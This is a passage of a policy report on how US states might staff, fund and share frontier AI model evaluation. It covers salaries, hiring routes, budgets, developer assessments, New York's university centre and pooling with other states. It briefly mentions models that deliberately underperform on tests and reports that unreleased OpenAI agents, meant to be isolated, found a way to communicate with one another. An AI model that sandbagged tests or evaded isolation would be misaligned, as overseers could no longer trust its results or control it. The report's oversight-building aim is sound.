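If GovOps spends a year looking for an evaluator, it might also lose the post before filling it. The first item at a 2026 state Senate hearing was the elimination of vacant positions, according to a CalMatters transcript.

Abridged reports that the statewide vacancy rate fell from 17.1% in 2025 to 15.7% in 2026. About 20,000 of the state's nearly 246,000 workers, or roughly 8%, retire or resign each year. At that rate, a team of five has about a one-in-three chance of losing somebody within a year. The chance is probably higher for a team of evaluators, who have unusually good offers elsewhere.

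California received more than 1.4 million job applications over most of 2025, according to CalHR's *California Fast-Tracks Hiring* (2025), so applicants in general are not scarce. But that total does not show how hard it is to hire technical specialists. Minnesota collects better evidence. State law requires Minnesota Management and Budget's *State Agency Open Positions Report* (2026) to identify openings unfilled for six months and the job classes that take longest to fill. A state with new AI duties could publish the same figures for its technical posts.

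States are making more progress with other AI skills. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) rated all 50 states and Washington, D.C. on their use of AI in government. It placed New York among 11 "advanced" jurisdictions for readiness, with California and Illinois one level below. The capacity part of this rating covers AI literacy, staff training and informed purchasing. An employee can excel in all these areas without knowing how to draw out a model's hidden abilities or tell whether it is deliberately underperforming. The analysis also found that few states systematically measure whether their AI tools work. In that category, 29 of the 51 jurisdictions received the lowest rating and none received the highest.

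Job titles can hide the same difference. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *Senior Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Web Application Developer* builds software. The New York State Attorney General's *Director of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Analytics* manages the office's own AI and is paid $142,032 to $149,287. AISI's red team wants people who have trained or attacked large language models and published research about it, and a governor could announce a dozen AI hires without adding anyone with that experience.

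Filling technical posts also does not guarantee that a department can carry out a technical law. In 2023 the California Legislature told the Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system used by state agencies. *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026) reports that the department emailed agencies twice and then said there were none. Yet the state's unemployment office was using an algorithm to score applications for likely fraud. Some of the paper's other examples, such as a chatbot for students, may not meet the law's definition of high risk, but the fraud score appears to. The Department of Technology had about 1,100 authorised posts and a fairly low vacancy rate, so it probably lacked time, priority or the right specialists more than it lacked employees.

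### Ways around the ordinary rules

New York's civil service law lets the state exempt a post from competitive exams where they are impractical. DFS has used this exemption for DIGIT's assistant directors, so it can choose an experienced tester who has never taken a state exam. But the department can dismiss both assistant directors at will, and their appointments need approval from the governor's appointments office and the budget division. An evaluator whom the governor's allies can dismiss may hesitate to report bad news about an important company.

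California has less freedom because its constitution puts every state employee in the civil service except those it lists as exempt. The Legislature therefore could not exempt a technical unit by passing an ordinary law. Departments can use Career Executive Assignments, a flexible arrangement for senior managers, but they must still score the application as an exam.

AISI's highest salary consists of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 technical allowance, which lets the institute compete for specialists without raising everyone's base salary. New York offers a smaller supplement. It advertised an *Information Technology Specialist 2 (Programming)* job at $65,001 to $82,656, plus $8,928 for positions in and around New York City. California can authorise a starting salary above the minimum for someone with extraordinary qualifications, but only within the classification's range, so an evaluator's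 starting pay could rise by at most $38,796.

States can pay much more when they decide to. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Deputy Superintendent for Cybersecurity Intelligence* (2026) lists a salary of up to $213,995, more than the federal centre's maximum. That post is more senior than a model evaluator's, so using its range would mean paying a specialist like an executive. Unions and other employees could reasonably ask why AI specialists should be an exception.

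**Fixed-term jobs and fellowships.** The federal government can hire without ranking candidates against each other when there is a severe shortage of them. NIST used this power to recruit for its agent security team. The appointments could last up to four years, which is long enough for an evaluator to build tests and train a successor.

Fellowships are usually shorter. *New Jersey, Virginia Can Lead the Nation By Building 'AI Resilience Cohorts'* (Soto and Downing 2026) proposes placing six early-career technologists in state agencies for ten months, at a total cost of $450,000. Governors could pay for this from federal workforce funds they already control. The fellows could work as contractors or temporary staff, which avoids the slow classification process, but California's constitution limits temporary appointments to nine months in any twelve. California also has a science and technology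 fellowship, which Siegel Singh says will place more AI experts in agencies or the Legislature. Fellows could compare developers' frameworks and prepare questions, but a state should not ask a recent graduate to run a dangerous test without someone experienced present.

A seconded expert works for the state temporarily while keeping a job elsewhere. Federal law allows such exchanges between federal agencies, states and universities, generally for up to two years with a possible extension. AISI's advertisement mentions staff on secondment, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reports that the federal centre has taken guest researchers. A state could have an experienced tester within months this way if another institution agreed to lend one. The expert's knowledge leaves with them unless they spend part of the secondment training permanent staff.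 Secondments from AI companies would raise conflicts of interest.

**University employment.** A university can hire a researcher to work on a government project. One example is NIST's *PREP Research Associate* (2026), a position on its generative AI programme through George Washington University. This could suit California especially well because its constitution exempts University of California employees from the civil service. But a university employee does not automatically have the state's powers. If SB 53 lets only certain officials read a document, the Legislature may have to authorise the researcher as well.

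**Contracts.** DIGIT plans to use contractors, overseen by an assistant director for operations (New York State Department of Financial Services, *Assistant Director for Operations*, 2026). In California, section 19130 of the Government Code restricts contracts for work that state employees could do. It allows contracts for work so specialised that the civil service lacks the necessary expertise, and for urgent, temporary or occasional work. GovOps could probably justify hiring an outside team to test one model for biological risks. A permanent contract would be harder to defend once the state had its own evaluators, and a union could challenge it before the State Personnel Board.

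The supply of outside evaluations is also limited, so a state with money for a contract might still have to wait. METR acknowledges in its own advertisement that its evaluations do not yet consistently have the scale, reliability and speed needed for a formal role in regulation.

California's agencies are already adopting generative AI under executive orders from 2023 and 2026. The Governor's Office lists Poppy, a tool built for government staff, and a partnership in which Anthropic supplies AI tools and training. A two-person team could use such tools to compare every version of a developer's framework or search test logs for cases worth reading. It would need to keep confidential filings out of systems that a rival developer could access, and it should not rely on Anthropic's model alone to check Anthropic's claims. Someone with experience would still have to catch answers that are confident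 but wrong.

### Is pay the real obstacle?

The salary gap is large enough that it probably matters, but AISI's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind even though it pays its most senior testers about $91,000 less than METR's minimum. Some of that difference reflects lower salaries in Britain generally. The federal centre is a closer comparison because it has an office in San Francisco, where it competes directly with the laboratories for staff. It has built several technical teams on salaries below $200,000.

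Both institutes offer the chance to test models before public release, which no state can yet promise. AISI also advertises ample computing power, freedom to publish and direct lines to the prime minister's office. A state evaluator would spend much of the week reading summaries written by people with better access. Doubling the salary would not change that, and it might attract people who would quit soon after learning what the job involves.

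California's state hospitals suggest that high pay alone may not fill specialist jobs. IVN's *California Prison Health Care Still Failing* reports that a psychiatrist at Atascadero State Hospital could earn more than $397,000 in base pay, compared with a statewide average of $328,560 for psychiatrists. Psychiatrists still had the highest vacancy rate there. The California State Auditor heard several explanations for vacancies at the three facilities it reviewed, including dangerous work, a shortage of professionals and low pay. Private hospitals nearby offered hiring bonuses of up to $90,000, so pay may still have been part of the problem. Evaluating AI models is less dangerous work, but states also have to compete for a small number of specialists to do it.

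Interest in the mission appears strong. The Federation of American Scientists, which published Soto and Downing's proposal, received 3,700 applications for its 2026 AI safety fellowships. Many of those applicants were probably early in their careers, so the figure is stronger evidence that a state could find capable assistants than someone to lead a test.

Faster hiring can also help. Pennsylvania cut its hiring time by 42%, partly by limiting most applications for non-civil-service jobs to five days, according to Central Penn Business Journal's *Shapiro administration cuts Pa. state hiring time*. Vacancies in permitting, licensing and certification jobs fell from 14% to about 5%. But these jobs are much easier to fill than a model evaluator's, and good evaluators expect a demanding selection process. METR uses work tests and a trial of about two days, and AISI lists up to six stages. Candidates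 may be more willing to take several rounds of technical tests than to wait months without news while officials approve the post.

Location and nationality requirements may exclude more people than slow hiring does. Most California state employees must now work in the office four days a week, according to Abridged, and many of the agencies' offices are in Sacramento, well over an hour from San Francisco. METR also expects its technical staff in the office three to five days a week, but its office is in Berkeley, where many of them already live. DFS does not sponsor work visas, while METR probably can for this kind of job and AISI may hire people of any nationality. The federal centre requires US citizenship, so a state willing to sponsor visas could recruit researchers whom the centre must turn away.

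Job security is the traditional advantage of government work, and California state employees gain permanent status within a year. That security is probably worth less to someone who could quickly find another job, but it might appeal more to an experienced evaluator with a family who is tired of working for start-ups. The exempt posts that make hiring easier do not offer it.

The salaries New York already offers are probably enough to hire staff who read filings and question developers, but probably too low to hire someone who can lead a model evaluation. The first $50,000 of a raise would do more to attract such a person if the job also came with computing power and a developer's agreement to provide access. New York could test whether its pay is too low fairly cheaply by advertising one exempt evaluator post at the salary it offers its cybersecurity chief. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page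 showed in late September that none of the federal centre's teams was hiring, so a state would have one less competitor for now.

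## What the capacity costs and who pays

A unit that tests frontier models has to pay for computing, secure rooms, human testers and outside contractors, which together could cost as much as salaries. No state appears to have published a budget for such a unit. The official estimates cover lawyers and administrators, a single technical post, or a commission with much wider duties.

### What the official estimates cover

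The largest figure is from January, when the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and the state's Department of Finance estimated that a proposed California AI Safety Commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Its seven members and their staff would have registered AI companies, reviewed their plans for preventing harm (including job losses), certified outside evaluators and issued emergency orders. They could also have delayed an increase in a model's capabilities. The estimate covers technical experts, investigations and audits, but it is not broken down, so the amount expected for testing is unknown.

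The commission never went to a vote. Alexander Oldham filed the proposal as a ballot initiative in December 2025. It needed 546,651 valid signatures, and he could start collecting them on February 5, 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. He withdrew it three weeks later, according to Hackeling's notice to county election officials, *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (2026). The text is still useful for its unusually detailed plan for funding a state AI regulator.

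The estimate for SB 53 is much smaller. In August 2025 the Assembly Appropriations Committee reported that the attorney general's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight posts: attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department said it could not absorb the cost. GovOps wanted another $2.5 million to plan the CalCompute cluster, which would have paid for a report on how to build it but no computers.

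These figures date from before incident reporting moved from the attorney general to Cal OES. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still repeated them in its September analysis of the new version.

For the 2026-27 budget, California's Department of Technology requested one permanent IT manager and $360,000 for one year of temporary staff or consultants to carry out SB 53, according to the California Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5's *Agenda* (2026). The department argued that this would build "durable in-house expertise", though only the manager's position would last beyond that year. The final appropriation may differ. The department's procurement office already had a growing AI workload of its own, with 193 generative AI cases since March 2025 and no extra staff since 2021.

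New York does not appear to have published a separate budget for DIGIT. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, described it as a "stand-alone office supported by DFS" that would deal with digital safety and technological governance generally. The RAISE Act lets DFS charge frontier developers only for the cost of administering that act, so DIGIT, with its wider remit, will need to track which staff hours it can bill to them.

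### Pricing a unit of twenty

At the rates ordinary state offices pay per post, twenty people would cost between $5 million and $6.5 million a year. The eight Department of Justice posts would have cost at most $250,000 each. GovOps asked for $2.8 million a year, after start-up costs, for a ten-person civil rights office, or about $281,000 a post. California budgeted $17.6 million for the 65 posts in its Office of Data and Innovation in 2025-26, or $271,000 each. In New York, PEF (2025), a union of state employees, reported a proposed DFS budget of $471 million for 1,441 staff, or $327,000 each.

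That would pay for an office that reads documents and questions developers. A testing unit costs more. The budget below is for a unit with the workload estimated earlier for a team of twenty, including three full evaluations, except that the unit would repeat an existing test on two models instead of four. This would leave time to supervise two outside evaluations in fields where the unit has no specialists.

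| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' pay | 12 people at $200,000 | $2.4 million |
| Other staff pay | 8 people at $150,000 | $1.2 million |
| Benefits | 64% of pay | $2.3 million |
| Office costs | $56,000 a person | $1.1 million |
| Computing and model use | $500,000 per full evaluation, $100,000 per repeated test | $1.7 million |
| Human baselines | One new set of long tasks | $1 million |
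| Secure facility | Sealed network, protected rooms and monitoring | $1 million |
| Outside evaluations | Two at $500,000 | $1 million |
| **Total** | | **$11.7 million** |

The benefits rate comes from a DFS account for which PEF lists $9.2 million in benefits and $14.5 million in pay. The office costs match GovOps's first-year request for its civil rights office. The prices of the secure facility and the outside evaluations are guesses, so a state should get quotes for both before relying on the total.

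Computing is probably the most uncertain item. The budget covers five investigations per full evaluation, each costing as much as Anthropic's $100,000 attack on HAWK. If each evaluation needed twenty, the total would rise by $4.5 million. By comparison, paying all twelve evaluators METR's minimum salary of $286,000 would add about $1.7 million, including benefits. A legislature that held down salaries to save money could therefore fund an expensive laboratory but fail to hire people good enough to run it.

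Oldham's initiative would have let the commission charge companies up to 0.5% of their California revenue. A developer with $10 billion in worldwide revenue, a tenth of it from California, would have paid at most $5 million, enough for twenty ordinary state employees but only 43% of the testing unit. Funding the whole unit at the maximum rate would take about $2.3 billion in California revenue across all the companies charged.

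### Taxpayers' money

California could pay for the unit from its General Fund, which holds most of the state's tax revenue. Developers would have no bill to dispute, but the unit would compete with schools and health care for money every year. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) describes a final agreement that balances the General Fund through the 2027-28 budget year but leaves deficits after that. Earlier in June, the committee had estimated the 2029-30 deficit at just under $10 billion under the Legislature's plan, down from $23 billion under the governor's January proposal. A unit that started in 2027 could face its first serious cuts just as its staff became experienced.

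These costs are small relative to a large agency's budget. The governor's proposal for Cal OES includes $3 billion and 1,914 positions (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). Spending $300,000 on one specialist to read frontier AI reports would take 0.01% of the proposed budget. Cal OES could probably afford that without a new tax or fee if the governor made it a priority.

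### Registration fees and assessments

A registration fee is the easiest charge to administer. Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, set three levels according to a company's California revenue:

- $250,000 below $100 million
- $1 million from $100 million to $1 billion
- $5 million above $1 billion

The commission would have credited this fee against the company's first annual assessment, a charge on regulated companies to cover the cost of regulating them. Later assessments would have ranged from $50,000 to $20 million. At the maximum rate of 0.5%, a company would have reached the $20 million limit at $4 billion of California revenue, and its payment alone would have more than covered the cost of the testing unit. A companion initiative would have charged AI companies organised as public benefit corporations between 1% and 2% of their California revenue,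 according to *All Initiatives* (California Legislative Analyst's Office). Oldham withdrew that measure on the same day (Hackeling, 2026, *Withdrawal of 2010, Related to Artificial Intelligence*).

New York bases its charges on the cost of the office rather than the companies' revenue. The New York State Department of Financial Services told legislators in 2025 that assessments on the firms it regulates covered its whole budget, with no General Fund money. The RAISE Act extends this model to AI by requiring large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of all direct and indirect costs of administering the act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier versions of the bill had no such charge, and neither does California's law.

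If DIGIT's frontier work cost $11.7 million and six developers split it equally, each would pay just under $2 million. If one left the New York market, the other five would each pay about $2.3 million and DIGIT's budget would stay the same. Under the California initiative, the commission would have lost the departing company's payment unless it had room to raise its rate.

The act does not define the shares, though. DFS could divide the cost equally, by revenue or by number of models. A developer with half the group's revenue would pay three times as much under a revenue-based split as under an equal one. DFS should settle the method by regulation before it sends the first bills, because the companies that lose from its choice may challenge it in court.

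The New York charge would also be difficult to avoid. A large frontier developer cannot legally develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing its disclosure statement and paying its share. If it pays late, the office can, after a hearing, impose a penalty equal to the amount owed. A developer that moved its staff elsewhere would still owe the charge while New Yorkers could use its models. The California initiative would have covered only companies with substantial frontier research in the state, so a developer could have escaped it by moving its laboratory, with 90 days' notice. The California Legislative Analyst's Office warned that the measure might change companies' investment decisions.

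Assessments protect a regulator from individual companies better than from the industry as a whole. A company can replace an auditor it hired with a more agreeable one, but it cannot stop funding DIGIT after a critical finding. DFS spreads its ordinary costs over more than 3,000 financial institutions, an average of about $157,000 each, so few have much reason to fight a small increase. Half a dozen AI developers paying $2 million each would notice the cost of every new position and could easily coordinate a campaign against it.

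### Who controls the money once it arrives

An office that charges companies fees can still depend on the annual budget. SB 1047's Frontier Model Division, for example, would have needed the Legislature's approval to spend the fees it collected, and legislators could have withheld that approval in a bad budget year.

California's public broadband network uses a dedicated fund instead. Internet providers and other users pay into it, and the Department of Technology can spend the money without returning to the Legislature each year, an arrangement called a continuous appropriation. According to the California Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5, that authority expires in July 2027, and the department asked for an extension to 2031 so that it would not suddenly need new legislation to pay its operating bills. An AI unit with the same arrangement could more confidently offer specialists permanent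 jobs.

The disadvantage is that legislators would have less control over an office that was wasting money or treating companies unfairly. A fixed term of about five years, with published accounts, would be a reasonable compromise. The initiative went much further and would have required a two-thirds vote in each house to amend it and voters' consent to weaken it. That would have made its funding very secure but its mistakes very hard to correct.

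Secure funding would have mattered particularly for that commission because of its deadlines. If the commission didn't respond in time to a company's notice that it planned to expand a model's capabilities, the law would have treated the expansion as approved. Cutting the commission's staff would therefore have loosened the rules without a vote to change them.

### Penalties and charges for each evaluation

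Penalties are a poor way to pay a testing unit's salaries. Under the RAISE Act, the state would have to collect five maximum penalties from the same company to fund the unit for a year. A unit funded only by penalties would have no income if every developer obeyed the law.

A regulator that keeps its own fines also has a financial reason to find violations. The initiative would have put penalties of up to 20% of California revenue into the commission's own fund. The fund could also have accepted gifts, and its list of permitted sources did not exclude AI companies. If assessments already covered the budget, sending penalties to the General Fund and refusing developers' gifts would avoid both problems at little cost.

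Charging a developer a fee for each evaluation would take a larger share of revenue from a small company than from a large one. In the worked budget, a full evaluation costs about $2.4 million, including its share of salaries, facilities and human baselines. That is nearly 0.5% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, but it would be trivial for the largest developers. The fairness argument for charging this way is that a company that releases four models a year creates more work than a company that releases one.

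As long as officials have no express right to require a test, a developer could avoid a $2.4 million bill by refusing to volunteer its model. Even if officials could compel testing, the unit's income would depend on how many evaluations it carried out, so it would have a reason to choose quick, routine tests over building new ones. It would also struggle to pay its engineers in a quarter with no model releases.

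Such income can change quickly. At California's Office of Data and Innovation, planned spending from a dedicated services fund fell from $16 million in 2024-25 to nothing in 2025-26, while General Fund money stayed at about $17.6 million. Charges for individual evaluations would work better as a supplement, for example to recover the cost of computing time on an unusually large model.

An annual assessment on all large developers is probably the best main source of money, but it cannot cover costs in the months before the first bills go out. DIGIT, for example, is already paying staff before the RAISE Act takes effect. Unless the state gave DIGIT separate start-up money, banks and insurers may have covered those costs through their own assessments. To fill this gap, the initiative had the attorney general collect registration fees until the commission opened. If the fees fell short, the state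 could lend the commission up to $10 million from the General Fund, to be repaid with interest within three years. The full loan would keep the testing unit running for about ten months.

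## Borrowing expertise from universities, federal agencies and other states

A state that can't yet afford its own testing unit can ask another public body to do part of the work. New York has turned to its universities, and states could also turn to federal testers or to each other. Borrowed experts usually answer to another employer, so their value depends on the terms of the agreement: who runs the test, who can publish the result, how soon the other body can start and when it can withdraw.

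### New York's university centre

On November 10, 2026, the day DIGIT's registration portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports that more than 80 scientists will independently evaluate the most advanced AI models and develop tools and standards for assessing them. The scientists will stay at their home institutions around the state. The interim co-directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia University.

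This is more ambitious than what the university described earlier in the year. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* gives five examples of its researchers' work, including reducing clickbait and building robots for visually impaired people. Only one, on making large AI models more secure, is close to frontier model evaluation. The wider network should help, since the state plans to recruit nationally in fields such as biosecurity, hardware security and the behaviour of AI systems that act on their own. But the announced fields do not include elicitation, which is getting the best performance out of a model, and a professor who studies how models work may have little practice at it.

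The centre has $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state. Binghamton University says the donations pay for leadership, researchers and their projects, while the state money is for a building and equipment. The state has also promised operating support, but the coverage of the launch gives no amount. The donations alone would fund the $11.7 million-a-year testing unit priced earlier for about two and a half years. Divided among 80 scientists, they come to $375,000 each, little more than the cost of one state employee for one year. Most of the scientists will therefore probably stay on their universities' payrolls and work part-time for the centre.

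Part-time experts can do a lot of work in total but still take too long to finish an evaluation. If all 80 worked one day a week for 40 weeks, they would supply 640 person-weeks a year, compared with 480 from a state team of twenty. But an evaluation that takes ten full-time specialists ten weeks would take them 50 weeks at one day a week, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. The centre will need a small full-time core to run urgent tests, with professors helping to choose which threats to test for and to interpret the results.

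### What the centre can see

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the centre will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. This is a sensible place to start because the frameworks will be public and the scientists can read them without new legal power.

Confidential filings are harder to share. DIGIT's permission to pass them to other government bodies might cover Binghamton, a state university, but Columbia is private, so DIGIT might be unable to show a report to one of the centre's own directors. It could probably solve this by hiring selected scientists as part-time staff or contractors, bound by the same duty of secrecy as its employees.

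The centre's biggest limitation is access to models. Although Hochul said at the launch that the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word", the state has no express power to test a model. The centre therefore has no such power either, and a developer could limit the scientists to the public version available to any customer.

New York may change this. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second act that would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models and require independent audits. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reports that Hochul plans to propose further AI safety laws. Legislators who want the centre to test unreleased models should name it in the law, because a power granted only to DIGIT may not extend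 to a network of university employees.

The parties should agree on who controls the findings before any test begins. Academics need to publish to advance their careers, a developer will want to protect its secrets, and DIGIT may want to withhold a result while the attorney general prepares a case. A reasonable contract would give the developer a short period to request redactions and the scientists the same disclosure rights that METR secured from Anthropic.

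A governor can't dismiss a tenured professor at Columbia for publishing an awkward result, whereas the state can dismiss DIGIT's assistant directors at will. This independence is an advantage of university employment, but it also means that DIGIT can't order the professor to drop a research project and test a new model within days.

### Public computing and closed models

The centre will use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing project for research in New York. California's equivalent, CalCompute, is still a plan. Under SB 53, a consortium of academics, worker representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts must design it, preferably to be housed within the University of California. GovOps must report on the design to the Legislature by January 1, 2027. Even if the report is favourable, legislators would have to fund the machines, and the next state budget does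 not start until that July. California's evaluators should probably not count on using CalCompute before 2028.

Public computing is also of limited use for testing frontier models. To run a model on its own machines, a state needs the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic guard closely. Testers normally send their questions to the developer's servers and pay for each use. A larger public cluster would not reduce that bill or make the developer more willing to remove safeguards.

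A cluster would be very useful for evaluating open-weight models, which anyone can download. A state could run these models without the developer's permission and remove their safeguards through further training. It could also use the cluster to simulate networks for a model to attack, or to search millions of test logs. Binghamton's scientists could therefore fully evaluate an open-weight model in 2027 under existing law. This would give them practice before a developer trusted them with a closed model, and might identify a dangerous model that falls below the thresholds in New York's law.

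Research clusters usually have queues, so a state that wants to test a model in the week of its release should reserve computing time, with the right to interrupt less urgent work.

### What Washington can lend

The federal centre, CAISI, tests models under agreements with their developers. States can read what it publishes, but none of the three state frontier laws entitles officials to its unpublished results. A developer's transparency report might show that a federal team tested a model, but not everything the team found.

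President Trump's June 2026 order does not solve this, because its framework for access before release is voluntary. To see the results, a state would probably need the consent of both the developer and the federal government.

The law firm Mintz (2026) notes that the White House's AI Action Plan also calls for an information-sharing centre linking CAISI with the Office of the National Cyber Director. The centre would share intelligence about AI-related threats among critical infrastructure sectors. A state that ran hospitals or worked with water utilities could benefit from a warning that criminals were using a particular model. But the warning might not include the evidence needed to judge whether the developer had tested the model properly.

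New York can borrow federal rules without relying on federal officials. Under the RAISE Act, as reproduced by IRMI, if DIGIT accepts a federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rule, a developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it also violates the state act. DIGIT can withdraw the option by revoking its regulation.

States could require developers to hand over a copy of any test report they receive from CAISI, as New York does with federal incident reports. The request would go to the company, so a hostile federal administration could not block it simply by failing to reply. The administration could still classify the report or make secrecy a condition of testing, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

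### If Washington refuses to cooperate

A state would lose most in the fields where the federal government controls the knowledge as well as the access. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because much of what a tester would need to know to recognise expert-level help with building one is classified. A state team could check whether a model repeats facts from public textbooks, but it could not safely or lawfully assemble an answer key for a weapon design.

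California has unusual access to people with this knowledge but does not control their work. The University of California manages Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and helps to manage Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design nuclear weapons. All three belong to the federal Department of Energy, so a Livermore physicist may need federal permission to examine a model for California.

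Cybersecurity depends much less on the federal government. States can hire people who have defended real networks and can build replicas of such networks, though they would lack federal intelligence about current attacks. Biology falls somewhere in between, because universities employ many virologists but the most dangerous details require strict security.

States would also lose a second opinion. If a developer and a state's contractor disagreed about a test, CAISI would be an obvious choice to repeat it. Britain's AISI might help, and it has published some of its findings, but it has its own priorities and also depends on developers for access.

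Federal help could disappear quickly for political reasons. The administration that oversees CAISI has created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so it might not want to help a state enforce one. A state should use federal results when it can get them, but its own office should be able to read filings, question developers and commission a basic test without federal help. Congress could make that help more reliable by amending any of the frontier AI bills now before it to include a duty to share findings with qualified states.

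### A federal grant programme

Money might be easier to share than access. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 paper *A Grant Program to Enhance State and Local Government AI Capacity* proposes $55 million over three years to cover ten state pilot projects, at up to $5 million each, and administrative costs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would run the programme, which is modelled on a 2021 cybersecurity programme that has given states almost $1 billion.

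The proposal is about governments using AI safely, and each project would address cybersecurity, energy use or data privacy. For example, a city might test an AI dispatcher for emergency calls and protect it against manipulation by attackers. The grant is supposed to produce a working application, and the state would report on the risks it found, which ones it chose to reduce and what happened after launch. Part of the money would go towards recruiting and keeping AI professionals.

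This would build some relevant skills. Someone who has spent a year trying to trick an AI emergency dispatcher into ignoring a caller has learned more about testing AI than someone who has only read company frameworks, but they would not have learned to measure whether a frontier model could help make a biological weapon. A maximum grant would provide about $1.7 million a year, roughly 14% of the testing unit's cost.

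The proposal mentions NIST, CAISI's parent body, as an alternative to CISA. NIST would suit frontier evaluation better, particularly if Congress allowed grants for building and repeating model tests. The requirement that grantees publish their tools and guidance, and meet twice a year to compare results, is worth keeping because it would let a state that received no grant reuse another state's work. Test questions would have to stay private, though.

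A three-year grant can buy equipment or pay for human baselines, but it is a poor way to fund permanent jobs. The proposal would also align state work with federal guidance, including the Trump administration's, so a state whose methods differed might have trouble renewing its funding.

### Common forms, shared examinations and a joint laboratory

States could also pool their resources. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that laws in California, New York and Illinois and proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities, above all that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. That is enough agreement for states to cooperate in several ways.

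| Arrangement | What the states share | Main legal obstacle | If one of three states leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common reporting form | Questions and format | Only New York has a general power to add questions by rule | The others keep the form |
| Shared examination | Specialists, evidence and a report | California's limits on passing on confidential material | The others lose evidence obtained under that state's powers |
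| Joint laboratory | Staff, equipment and budget | An agreement on control, and money from each state | Each remaining share of an $11.7 million budget rises from $3.9 million to $5.9 million |

A common form is the cheapest option and could start first. A developer could fill it in once and send it to all three states, so California would not have to work out whether it may forward a report to New York. New York could use its rulemaking power to ask for details such as the model's version and the test budget. California and Illinois could then ask the developer for the same answers, although it could decline.

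Comparing filings could be especially useful for models that the public never sees. Narayan points out that most of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face breach were instances of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate. Three officials with different backgrounds, working from the same form, would be more likely than one official to notice a test missing from a summary of such a model's risks.

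The states could go further by examining one developer's claim together, with each contributing a specialist and all agreeing on the questions beforehand. California might supply a biologist, New York a cyber expert and Illinois someone who understands its audits. They would still need the developer's cooperation, but a company might prefer one joint request to three.

### The insurance precedent

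State insurance regulators have pooled their expertise for more than a century. When an insurer sells policies in 40 states, the state where it is legally based leads the examination of its finances, usually at least once every five years. The other states can rely on that report instead of each doing a full examination.

They can do so because the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, runs an accreditation system. The NAIC set it up around 1990, after several large insurers failed. Reviewers from outside the state check whether it has the necessary laws, enough qualified staff and access to specialists such as actuaries. They also read examination files to see whether the staff did the work properly. Each state has a full review every five years and lighter checks in between. All 50 states have earned accreditation.

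The NAIC also employs experts whom few states could justify hiring alone. Its Securities Valuation Office assesses the credit quality of insurers' investments, so a small state does not need its own team of bond analysts. A committee of experienced regulators reviews large insurers that may be in trouble and can press the home state to act. Without that pressure, the home state may be reluctant to be tough on a major local employer.

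Frontier AI regulators could adopt the practice of reviewing working files. If New York wanted to rely on a California test, its staff could check the threshold, the number of attempts, the elicitation methods and a sample of the logs. This would be much more informative than checking that California had a testing office.

The rest of the system would be harder to copy. Insurance regulators have a legal right to examine a company's books, and insurers file their accounts in a standard format. State AI officials have no comparable right to test a model, and testing methods are still changing. Examinations every five years are reasonable for an insurer whose obligations develop over decades, but an AI model may be out of date in ten weeks.

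Insurers are based all over the country. Connecticut and Iowa rely on each other's examiners, so each has a reason to keep the other's standards high. But most leading AI developers are in California, so California would be the home examiner for nearly all of them. Other states would depend on its work and have little to offer in return except money and specialists. Rotating the lead among states would spread the experience, if each state had at least one person who could lead.

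Congress has left insurance regulation largely to the states since 1945, which gave them time to build shared institutions. AI regulators have no assurance that Congress will do the same for them. A formal compact between states can also require Congress's consent if it encroaches on federal power. A contract among three agencies to share specialists for one examination would be quicker to arrange, and it would let the states find out whether they work well together before committing to a joint laboratory.

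## Licensing private evaluators

States could also borrow expertise from private evaluators such as METR by licensing them and acting on their findings. These evaluators already have access to frontier models before release, which no state agency has. California has a similar arrangement for smog checks, which private garages carry out. The state catches bad garages partly by sending in undercover cars with planted faults. But California knows how to run a smog check and could easily repeat one, whereas a state that licensed AI evaluators would be supervising work that its own staff cannot yet do.

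### How an evaluator becomes an IVO

SB 813 creates an official status for these evaluators, the independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO is an AI auditor that GovOps has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and systems. Senator McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary framework, and the enacted text in GovBuddy imposes few obligations on anyone except GovOps.

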